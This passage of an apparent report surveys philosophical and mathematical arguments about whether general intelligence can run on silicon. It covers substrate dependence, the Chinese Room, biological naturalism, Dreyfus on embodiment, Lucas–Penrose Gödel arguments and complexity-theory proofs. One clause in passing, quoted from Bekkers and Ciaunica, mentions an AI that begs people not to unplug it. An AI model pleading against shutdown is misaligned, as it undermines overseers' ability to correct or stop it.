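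Cao illustrates the point with colour. A brain's greyish pink has nothing to do with how it works, so in theory a green brain could work just as well. But probably no set of green materials has all the right chemical properties, so nobody could build one. A computer might simulate the chemistry instead, but simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing.

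Godfrey-Smith (2023) raises a second objection in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*. He thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't make sense, because systems can only be more or less similar in what they do. A replacement neuron might respond a millisecond late or release slightly too few ions. As the surgeon replaces more neurons, these differences build up, and the person begins to behave differently.

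Chalmers replies that real neurons are noisy. The same neuron could respond to the same situation in a range of ways, so a chip only has to stay within that range. Godfrey-Smith answers that this works for a single response but not over a lifetime, because a neuron's activity changes how it responds later, so small differences compound.

Godfrey-Smith is probably right that the person with chips would gradually diverge from who they would otherwise have been. But, as with a simulated brain, this needn't make them less generally intelligent. He says himself that his argument doesn't show that biological details are important, or rule out a present-day computer reproducing everything that matters much.

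Godfrey-Smith's earlier paper, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, makes a stronger case for metabolism. He describes the inside of a cell as a storm in which water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell gets things done by nudging this random motion in useful directions. He argues that an ordinary computer has no comparable activity, so there is no reason to think it could have experience like ours. But he accepts that a robot with no metabolism can really learn and perceive, in a reasonably broad sense of those words.

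### Equal performance without equal parts

A dialysis machine removes waste from the blood without containing any kidney cells. It doesn't do everything a kidney does. Kidneys also make a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, so many dialysis patients need that hormone as a drug. Similarly, an AGI has to do what people can do with their minds, but it doesn't have to do everything a brain does.

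Cao objects to one version of this reply, which holds that problem-solving must be multiply realisable because an answer is the same whether it is spoken or shown on a screen. She argues that this shows only that the *output* can take many forms, not that many kinds of process could produce it. A chess move is the same on a screen or a wooden board, but that doesn't show what kinds of system can work out a good one. She is right, so the case for silicon needs examples of machines that produce good answers by their own methods. Chess programs do so without any of the chemistry described above, as does GPT-6 Astra, whose results on unfamiliar puzzles are a broader example.

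Cao allows for results like these. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities in other materials, and mentions artificial networks that imitate parts of human vision. She doubts that the whole collection of states and processes in a human mind can be reproduced this way. AGI falls between these two cases because it needs a very wide range of abilities, but not every state that accompanies them in people, such as hunger, which affects concentration. So her argument counts strongly against an exact copy of a mind on a chip, and much less strongly against AGI.

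In another reply, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta notes that living systems keep working while their parts constantly change, much as a tornado keeps its spiral while air flows through it. The patterns that matter for thinking might therefore exist at a level above individual cells, where other materials could reproduce them. Cao doubts that such patterns exist, and neuroscience has not settled the question.

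Biology might still contribute something to performance that engineers have overlooked. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that neurons have to compete for energy and that this competition may be essential to intelligence. *questioning computationalism* gives the obvious reply that software can simulate competition. Genetic algorithms have done so for decades by producing many candidate solutions, discarding the worst and making altered copies of the best. Its author nonetheless came to see some merit in Dennett's idea. If competition does matter, engineers will have learned something about the organisation an AGI needs, and they can try to provide it by other means.

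### Porcelain and computers

If equal performance is enough for AGI, a system does not need to resemble a brain, and resembling one is not good evidence of AGI. *Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about cognitive science by comparing two historical attempts to copy something.

For centuries, Europeans tried to make Chinese porcelain. They experimented with glass, soapstone and animal bones, and sent spies to learn the recipe. The alchemist Johann Böttger produced true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. Only a few recipes work, and one tests whether a new material is porcelain by comparing its properties with those of the original. A closer match is better.

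In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies set out to copy IBM's System/360 computers. The first of their machines was ready by 1971. It had to run the same programs as IBM's computers, but its circuits did not have to match theirs. One model, the ES-1040, combined features that no single IBM model had together.

Guest and colleagues argue that researchers who believe the mind is a computer often reason in a way that conflicts with that belief. These researchers compare activity inside an artificial network with recordings from a brain, and treat a close match as evidence that both work in the same way. But two identical laptops can show different things on their screens, and two very different computers can play the same video. If the mind is a computer, then an unlimited number of different machines could do what it does.

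They are therefore criticizing a method of studying the mind, and they don't argue that thinking requires neurons. Their criticism does weaken one argument for AGI, which is that a network must be on the way to human intelligence because it resembles the brain.

Copying a mind would probably be much harder than copying a computer. The Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers had IBM's documents and knew how computers work in general. Nobody designed the brain, so there are no plans to work from. A copy may also be hard to check, because no algorithm can determine, for every pair of computers, whether they would always give the same results. But an AGI doesn't have to match any particular person exactly, so we can test it as employers test people, by how well it does the work.

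### Thagard's argument from energy

In 2022 Thagard argued that philosophers had wrongly ignored energy. Turing's universal machine has no power supply, but every real brain or computer needs one. He summarised his argument in four steps:

1. Real-world information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

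Thagard uses "depends on" to mean that changes in one thing cause important changes in another. Neurons run on glucose and chips on electricity, and this affects how much each can do for a given amount of energy. Efficiency also affects survival. An animal that takes too long to recognise a predator will be eaten, and one whose brain uses more energy than it can find in food will starve. Thagard concludes that two systems could eventually compute the same thing and still not be equivalent.

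He acknowledges that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. There is also a gap between the third and fourth steps, because a material can affect how quickly or efficiently a system performs a task without affecting whether it can perform it. For example, a cyclist and a van driver use different fuel to deliver the same letter. The argument is therefore effective against the claim that any material will do, but has little force against the claim that many materials will do if they can support the right organisation at the right speed, since that claim already includes a condition about speed.

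*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) agrees that intelligence is "not strictly substrate-independent", because a material's physical properties limit how efficiently a system can process information. It describes one kind of algorithm as logically valid but wasteful of energy. That waste could make a system too expensive to run, but a data centre can still solve a problem while using far more power than a brain. Thagard says that thinking depends on energy, but that this does not make AI impossible, and that engineers might achieve full AI by ignoring how human minds work.

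### What it would take to rule out silicon

Silicon may be suitable for AGI even if strict substrate independence, the claim that any material will do, is false. Similarly, the fact that some materials can't support a bridge doesn't show that steel can't.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections to conscious digital machines into three degrees. Some reject the theory that consciousness depends only on computation, but leave open whether a digital machine could be conscious. Others hold that the right structure would be very hard to achieve in such a machine, and the strongest that it would be impossible. The same distinctions help sort objections about abilities. Polger and Shapiro attack a common reason for believing in multiple realisability, and Thagard describes a practical difficulty. Cao argues that an exact duplicate of the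 brain's organisation may be impossible in very different materials. None of them shows that general intelligence on silicon is impossible.

To show that, a critic would have to identify something the brain does that any generally intelligent system would need. They would then have to show that no chip could do it, or anything else that served the same purpose, at a usable speed.

Learning from experience is a good candidate for the first part. Neurons constantly change their connections, while engineers design chips to change as little as possible with use, and an AGI would need to keep learning. But the second part is much harder to establish. A program can change its stored data after every event, even though the chip stays the same, and nobody has shown that such a program could never learn as well as a person does. If chips turned out to be unsuitable, engineers could still try other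 materials, including living neurons.

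## Does general intelligence need consciousness or a living body?

Many people who doubt that a machine could be an AGI argue that no machine could be conscious, understand anything or be alive. To reach a conclusion about AGI they need a further premise, which they often leave unstated. In full, the argument runs:

1. No computer can be conscious.
2. Nothing can do everything people can do with their minds unless it is conscious.
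3. So no computer can be an AGI.

The argument has the same form with "able to understand" or "alive" in place of "conscious." Most of the literature defends the claim that computers lack consciousness. But AGI is a matter of ability, so the conclusion depends just as much on the premise that ability requires consciousness.

### Searle's Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) presents the best-known argument about understanding. It argues against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. One such program, by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

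Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand:

1. He is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters look like meaningless squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. They call these a script, a story and questions, but he doesn't know that.
3. He also has rules in English, which tell him what characters to hand back. He identifies the characters only by their shapes.
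4. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
6. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

If the same people gave Searle stories in English, he would answer questions about them equally well, but he would know what the words meant. He concluded that a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

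According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle added that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would count as understanding things too.

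Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that a system inside the man can't understand anything the man doesn't. That isn't true of abilities in general. An emulator on a laptop can run an old Atari game that the laptop can't run directly. Defenders of the systems reply still have to explain why the memorised system would understand Chinese, and Searle is right that fluent answers alone don't prove that it does.

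According to the robot reply, a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, because its symbols would then be connected to things in the world. Searle answered that anyone who argues this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of the ones he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

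Philosophers still disagree about both replies. The fourth step is the important one for AGI, because there Searle grants that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. He makes the same point about a simpler machine, his adding machine, which can calculate although it understands nothing. The Chinese Room therefore can't show that a computer would fail at any task. Anyone who argues that computers will perform badly *because* they don't understand rejects Searle's starting assumption and needs a different argument.

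Searle wrote that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, and that one based on other chemistry might too. He objected to the idea that a program alone could be enough for thought.

He also compared simulated understanding to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet. The comparison doesn't work for every process. A simulated calculator really does add and multiply, as a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out. People dispute whether understanding is more like rain or addition, but planning a journey or translating a letter is like addition, because people can use a good plan or translation even if a simulation produced it.

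### Seth's biological naturalism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth starts from the theory that brains perceive by making predictions. The brain guesses what is causing the signals from the senses and revises its guess when the signals don't fit. For signals from inside the body, the main purpose of prediction is control. A predicted blood pressure, for example, can act as a target that the body adjusts to meet. Seth thinks that emotions depend on this kind of regulation, and that conscious perception in general may have evolved from the need to stay alive.

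This need extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts, whereas a car factory makes cars but doesn't make itself. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, which supports Cao's point that signalling and metabolism are hard to separate. Computer engineers, by contrast, design programs to be separate from the hardware that runs them. Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the present path and would probably have to be alive in some sense, though not necessarily made of carbon.

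Seth says he may be wrong, and other researchers have challenged how much he can conclude from biology. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness.

Seth's claim about intelligence is much weaker. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and considers it plausible that the laws of nature allow intelligence and consciousness to exist without each other. He says an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence, since computers do play chess. But he allows that some forms of intelligence may depend on living material in ways that no computer could adequately simulate. He mentions the biologist Michael Levin, who has argued for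 something like this, but doesn't identify any ability that computers could never have.

Bekkers and Ciaunica are more certain that AI can't be conscious. They call even the AI that begs people not to unplug it "at best a functional mimic". But a machine that could mimic everything an educated adult can do with her mind would be an AGI, even if it weren't conscious.

### Objections to experience and objections to ability

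Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines. Besides the three degrees of strength described earlier, they distinguish three levels: the outputs a system gives for each input, the procedure it uses, and its physical make-up.

| Level | Leaves digital consciousness open | Makes it very hard | Makes it impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | None | Too much computation | Gödel's theorem; chaos in the brain, body and environment |
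| Procedure | Hardware design; physical timing | What counts as a representation | Need for analogue processing |
| Physical make-up | Dependence on what a system *would* have done; self-producing life; quantum effects | Biological complexity | Integrated information; splitting one computer into two; electromagnetic fields |

Only the three objections in the top row directly concern what a computer can do. If sound, two of them would show that digital computers can't do something minds can, and the third would show that the computation would take too long.

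The remaining arguments mostly concern what a machine could experience. Suppose someone splits every wire in a computer lengthwise and separates the halves, so that two computers run the same program. Some philosophers find it absurd that this could turn one experience into two. Whether or not they are right, both computers would give the same answers as before.

The objection about analogue processing could also apply to a machine's abilities. Digital computers work with separate values such as 0 and 1, while analogue devices use quantities that vary continuously. Mathematicians have found equations that no digital computer can solve exactly but that an idealised analogue one could. If brains used such solutions to do something useful, a digital machine might be unable to match them. Campero and colleagues say it is not yet known whether brains do this.

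The table omits the Chinese Room because it is unclear whether the argument applies only to programs that handle symbols by explicit rules or to all computation. The table lists Seth's view under biological complexity, as a reason to think digital consciousness is unlikely but not impossible.

### Can ability exist without experience?

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Sixty-six of them estimated the probability that such minds are possible in principle. The median estimate was 90%, the mean was 86.4% and the most common was 100%. Some respondents pointed out that "possible" could mean either logically possible or allowed by the laws of nature.

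The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad found them through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. They warn that this probably attracted too many people who already took digital minds seriously. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

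*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is a larger and more representative survey on a different question. Caviola and Saad report that its 582 AI researchers gave a median probability of 70% that AI systems would have subjective experience by 2100, while 838 members of the American public gave 60%. Many informed people therefore reject the claim that no computer can be conscious, although a survey can't show that they are right.

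Caviola and Saad also asked participants how likely digital minds were to exist before AGI. The median answer was 27.5%. Some participants argued that economically valuable work doesn't require experience, which contradicts the bridging premise. But others may have given low answers because they expected AGI very soon, or thought that nobody would ever create a digital mind.

Blindsight suggests that some visual ability can exist without visual experience. People with this condition have damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision, and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. When researchers ask them to guess, many can still point to a light there or say which way it is moving. But their ability is much poorer than normal sight, and they seldom use it without prompting. Consciousness may therefore help people use what their brains detect, which gives the bridging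 premise some support.

Integrated information theory, one theory of consciousness, implies that a machine wouldn't need that help. It holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Campero and colleagues describe three tiny networks that all perform the same task, counting eight inputs and then producing an output. According to the theory, the first is highly integrated, the second is less so, and the third isn't a single integrated system. The theory also implies that a network in which signals travel only forwards has no consciousness, even though such a network can in principle reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs. If the theory is right, the bridging premise is false, though a forward-only network might have to be impractically large.

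Anyone who believes that no computer can be conscious must also accept that each new ability a computer gains doesn't need consciousness. Seth observed that AI at the time was weak at several things that seem closely connected with consciousness in people, such as coping quickly with new situations and learning from a few examples. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on unfamiliar puzzles. A defender of the bridging premise could reply that Astra is conscious, but then a computer can be conscious and the original argument fails. They could also reply that the abilities still missing are the ones that need consciousness. That may be true, but they would have to say which abilities these are and why. Otherwise, they will have to narrow their claim each time a machine improves.

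The bridging premise could be true without ruling out AGI. A few of Caviola and Saad's participants concluded that an AGI would be conscious, because they thought general intelligence needs emotional intelligence, which in turn needs experience.

### Dreyfus and the body

In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus argued that skill and common sense come from having a body with needs, and that computers without one would *perform* badly.

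One of his examples was betting on horses. A programmer can supply each horse's age and past results, but nobody can list in advance every other fact that might matter, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. Even with a very long list, the program would need rules for deciding which facts matter today, and more rules for deciding when to apply those rules.

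Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because their needs and bodies make certain things stand out. A tired walker sees a low wall as somewhere to sit, without consulting a list of facts about walls. A computer has no such needs or body, so Dreyfus expected it to depend on explicit rules, and he thought these would never be enough.

He was largely right about the programs of his time. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules over several decades, but Cyc never achieved anything like a person's common sense.

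Researchers on embodied cognition, who study how thinking depends on the body, have found other reasons to take Dreyfus seriously. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a small carousel. One kitten walked, turning the carousel, while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to guide their movements by sight. The passengers didn't blink at approaching objects or avoid a steep drop, although they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light. Kittens evidently need to move themselves to learn to use their sight, but this doesn't show that every learning system must.

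Human cases suggest that a person can think despite severe limits on movement. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, a highly intelligent woman who was born blind, had cerebral palsy and couldn't use her hands. She had learned about the world largely from books others read to her. Lenat cited her as evidence that a mind could acquire common sense without much use of a body. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that could move around in the world. He was right that she had a body, but her case still makes it hard to argue that common sense requires a wide range of physical skills.

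Language models are a more direct challenge to Dreyfus. They have no bodies, and they learn from enormous amounts of text instead of relying on hand-written rules about what is relevant. A current model can easily explain why a quarrel between a jockey and an owner might affect a race. His 1972 argument didn't allow for this. By the 1992 edition of his book, he had considered networks that learn from examples, and he argued that they would generalise as people do only if they shared our needs, desires and something like our bodies. Language models generalise well enough to hold a sensible conversation on almost any subject, so he seems to have set the requirement too high.

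A follower of Dreyfus can answer that the models got their common sense from text written by people with bodies, whose hunger, tiredness and sore feet affected what they wrote. This may well be true, but it weakens the case against AGI, because a machine that can learn from people's bodily experience may not need its own.

Research on robots also suggests that common sense can come from text. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model trained on text and images from the web and on recordings of robots. When asked for something to use as a hammer, it could choose a rock, though the recordings contained no example of this. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data. The robots still made mistakes, and neither result shows that a robot can match human dexterity.

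Whether AGI needs a body depends on how AGI is defined. One argument Caviola and Saad collected was that AGI would need a robot body because some economically valuable tasks are physical. A plumber needs hands to fit a pipe, but a plumber who became paralysed could still work out why a boiler keeps losing pressure and tell someone else how to fix it. The definition of AGI used here requires that mental ability but not the physical one.

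Even if intelligence did require a body with needs, the body might not have to be alive. Seth says that a robot could have real needs, such as maintaining its energy supply and avoiding damage, without rebuilding itself as a cell does. He suspects that AI systems may be limited to pursuing goals that people give them, whereas living things have their own. That might matter for an AGI that had to decide what was worth doing, but much human work also serves goals that someone else has set.

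Researchers don't yet know whether text, images and recordings contain enough to teach a machine all of a person's common sense. Today's systems still fail at most paid freelance projects, but the cause could be poor memory or training rather than the lack of a body. The evidence for Dreyfus would be stronger if robots learned a mental ability by acting in the world and similar systems without bodies repeatedly failed to learn it. Robots have had far less experience to learn from than language models, so a fair comparison may have to wait until robots have had more.

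## Have logic or complexity theory proved AGI impossible?

Objections based on consciousness or the body depend on disputed theories of the mind. A mathematical proof could be more decisive because it would rule out every attempt, as Lindemann's proof did for squaring the circle. Critics of AGI have presented two arguments as proofs of this kind. One dates from 1961 and uses a theorem of logic. The other appeared in 2024 and uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation different kinds of problem require.

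### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems. A formal system has axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and exact rules for deriving other statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can use it to prove both a statement and its opposite.

Gödel proved that no consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers. He found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be about proofs. For each system he could then write a statement, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, then G would be false, and the system could also prove G false, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

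In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. The argument runs:

1. Suppose that some machine can do all the mathematics a person can.
2. Every machine embodies a formal system, so the machine can prove only what that system can prove.
3. If the system is consistent, its statement G is true, but the machine cannot prove it.
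4. The person can see that the system is consistent, and therefore that G is true.
5. So the person can do some mathematics that the machine cannot, which contradicts step 1.
6. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so no machine can match a human mind.

According to Lucas, almost every mathematical logician he had asked admitted to similar thoughts but was reluctant to commit to them. He later wrote in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003) that he had wanted to show that minds are not Turing machines. Turing's theorem was easier to prove and applied directly to such machines, but Gödel's was more useful to him because it also concerns truth.

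Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second, he concluded more carefully that mathematicians do not find truths with an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classes this as a claim that human-level thought is uncomputable, but adds that Penrose allows thought to be another kind of computation, which no Turing machine can perform. Penrose's argument therefore applies only to AGI on digital computers. People still use it against AGI, for example in Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025).

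### Can people know that they are consistent?

Philosophers and logicians mostly object to step 4. Gödel proved that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. The person has an advantage only if they know that the system is consistent. Gödel showed in the same 1931 paper that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

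Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that a simple textbook system will not produce a contradiction. But the system in Lucas's argument has to include everything the person can prove, so they would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), a core objection to Lucas and Penrose is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

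The history of logic supports the objection. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic. He did not notice that the axioms led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him in 1902, when Frege's second volume was about to appear.

People might also be machines without being able to find out which machines they are, as the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967. Someone in that position could not identify their own system, so they could not write down its G, let alone see that it was true.

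Lucas's argument can also seem to prove too much. C. H. Whiteley objected in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) that nobody would settle the matter by what looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this doesn't make their minds more powerful than his.

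Lucas acknowledged that people make mistakes, but he argued that someone who notices a contradiction in their beliefs gives one of them up, whereas anyone can derive any statement from an inconsistent formal system. This is a fair description of people, but programmers can also write software that guesses, makes mistakes, detects contradictions and withdraws earlier claims. Gödel's theorem restricts such software no more than it restricts a fallible person. Turing had already made this point in a 1947 lecture, when he said that nothing follows from the theorems about how intelligent a machine might be if no one claims it is infallible.

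Panigrahy and Sharan prove a related theorem that makes the disputed assumption explicit. They consider an AI system that examines programs. It can answer "well-behaved" if a program always stops, "not well-behaved" if it doesn't, or "don't know". The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, and *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It is *human-level* only if it can solve every case for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three, by constructing a program, here called Q:

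1. Q receives another program, together with a record of the AI system examining that program.
2. Q checks the record. If the record is not genuine, or does not end with "well-behaved", Q stops.
3. Otherwise, Q runs the other program on that same input and then gives a different output.

If the system is accurate, Q always stops, because it only runs programs that stop. But the system can never classify Q as well-behaved. If it did, someone could give Q its own code and the record of that classification, and Q would then have to produce an output different from its own output. People who assume that the system is accurate can therefore prove that Q always stops, but the system cannot. Engineers could train a new version to handle Q, but the same method would produce another program that the new version could not handle.

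The people's advantage comes entirely from assuming that the system makes no mistakes. If it does make mistakes, Q might run for ever and their proof would be worthless. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show a difference between people and every AI system. Their standard for "human-level" is also far above this report's, since an educated adult makes mistakes and cannot solve every problem that some other person can. An AGI could match that adult without being accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense.

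### What "NP-hard" means

The argument from complexity theory concerns how long anyone would need to find a program that thinks as people do.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve.

Suppose a host is choosing guests under conditions such as "Ann, Ben or Cal must come" and "Ann or Dee must stay away". A condition is met if at least one of its options holds. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some guest list meets all the conditions. With 100 possible guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, and nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. But the host can quickly check any proposed list against the conditions.

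The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would lead to one for every problem in NP. Computer scientists usually prove that a new problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means showing that any fast method for solving it could be used to solve a known NP-hard problem quickly. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-hard.

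The claim that NP-hard problems lack fast algorithms rests on an unproved conjecture, P ≠ NP, which most experts believe. Even if the conjecture is true, it means only that no algorithm can solve *every* case of SAT in polynomial time. Many cases may still be easy.

For example, suppose every condition mentions only two guests:

- Ann or Ben must come.
- Ann or Cal must stay away.
- Cal or Dee must come.
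- Ann or Dee must stay away.
- Ben must stay away or Cal must come.

If Ann comes, Cal must stay away, so Dee must come. But Dee can't come if Ann does, so Ann must stay away. Then Ben must come, and so must Cal. This satisfies every condition, with or without Dee.

This version of the problem is called 2-SAT. When one possibility in a condition fails, only one other remains, so each guess leads to a chain of forced choices. If the chain ends without a contradiction, the host can keep those choices and move on to the remaining conditions. A computer needs to try each guest at most twice, so 2-SAT takes polynomial time. With three guests in a condition, ruling out Ann still leaves a choice between Ben and Cal, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

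Some cases with three possibilities in each condition are manageable too. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, discuss how a SAT-solving program settled in 2016 whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, far too many to check one at a time, but the program ruled out huge groups of them together.

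Dean and Naibo argue that finding proofs is inherently difficult. They treat it as the general problem of deciding whether any given statement follows from accepted axioms, which no algorithm can do for every statement. They expect open questions to remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people. But the lack of a general algorithm doesn't put any particular question out of reach, and AI systems have since settled several famous ones.

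### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues apply complexity theory to the search for human-like AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to produce it by machine learning under far better conditions than any real engineer has. Dr Ingenia has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The researchers also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists.

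They define Dr Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, using these terms:

- A situation *s* is a string of up to *n* zeros and ones, and a behaviour is another such string. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*.
- *D* is the distribution that provides the data. Each sample from it is a situation paired with something a person might do in that situation.
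- *K* is the maximum length of the program.
- δ(*n*) is the minimum probability that the learning method succeeds.
- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the resulting program must beat chance.

Given *K* and a way of sampling from *D*, Dr Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, that with probability at least δ(*n*) satisfies:

**Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)**

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour passes the same test. Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) can be very small, as long as they are "non-negligible", which means that for large *n* they stay above 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Suppose four of 16 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, so choosing at random works 25% of the time. If *n* is 100 and ε(*n*) is 1/*n*², the program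 needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time.

To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. They say themselves that it has no special connection to human cognition. Someone can draw samples from a distribution, each consisting of a string of *n* bits and a label of 0 or 1. They also receive a size limit, *k*, and a promise that one of two things is true:

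1. Some efficient program of size at most *k* predicts the label correctly every time.
2. No program of size at most *k* is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)).

They have to say which. Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the probability of success in AI-by-Learning. If *n* is 10,000 and δ is 0.5, the second case allows an advantage over coin-tossing of only 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

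Perfection can be hard to tell from chance because someone who doesn't have the perfect program may see no pattern in the labels, just as an encrypted message looks random to someone without the key. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that learning programs is NP-hard. It follows that the problem is intractable, under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, including algorithms that make random choices.

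Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a learning method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Give the method its samples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Test the program that the method produces on new samples.
4. Repeat this many times, though still only a polynomial number, and keep the best program.
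5. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
6. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time with high probability. No procedure can do that, so the supposed learning method does not exist.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" infers from a result it calls the Ingenia theorem that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it such as language or reasoning. Building each part separately would not help, the paper argues, because a quick way to build and combine the parts would also be a quick way to build the whole. It calls today's systems "decoys" that look human only until someone tests them rigorously.

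Even if all of this is right, it shows only that finding an AGI from examples of human behaviour is intractable, not that AGI is impossible in principle.

### Does the proof concern human behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in step 2 of the reduction. Dr Ingenia needs a method that can learn from human behaviour, but step 2 gives that method samples from any distribution that a fast program can generate, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. The method might fail on those and still learn well from human behaviour.

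The proof uses the same letter, *D*, for both. If *D* means human behaviour, van Rooij and colleagues have not reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to Dr Ingenia's problem. If *D* can be any distribution of this kind, the reduction works. But the theorem then shows only that no method can learn everything a fast program can generate, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The situations become photographs and the behaviours become labels such as "leopard". Nothing in the mathematics changes, so the same proof would imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable. But a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would even apply to sorting pictures into dark and bright ones, which is trivial.

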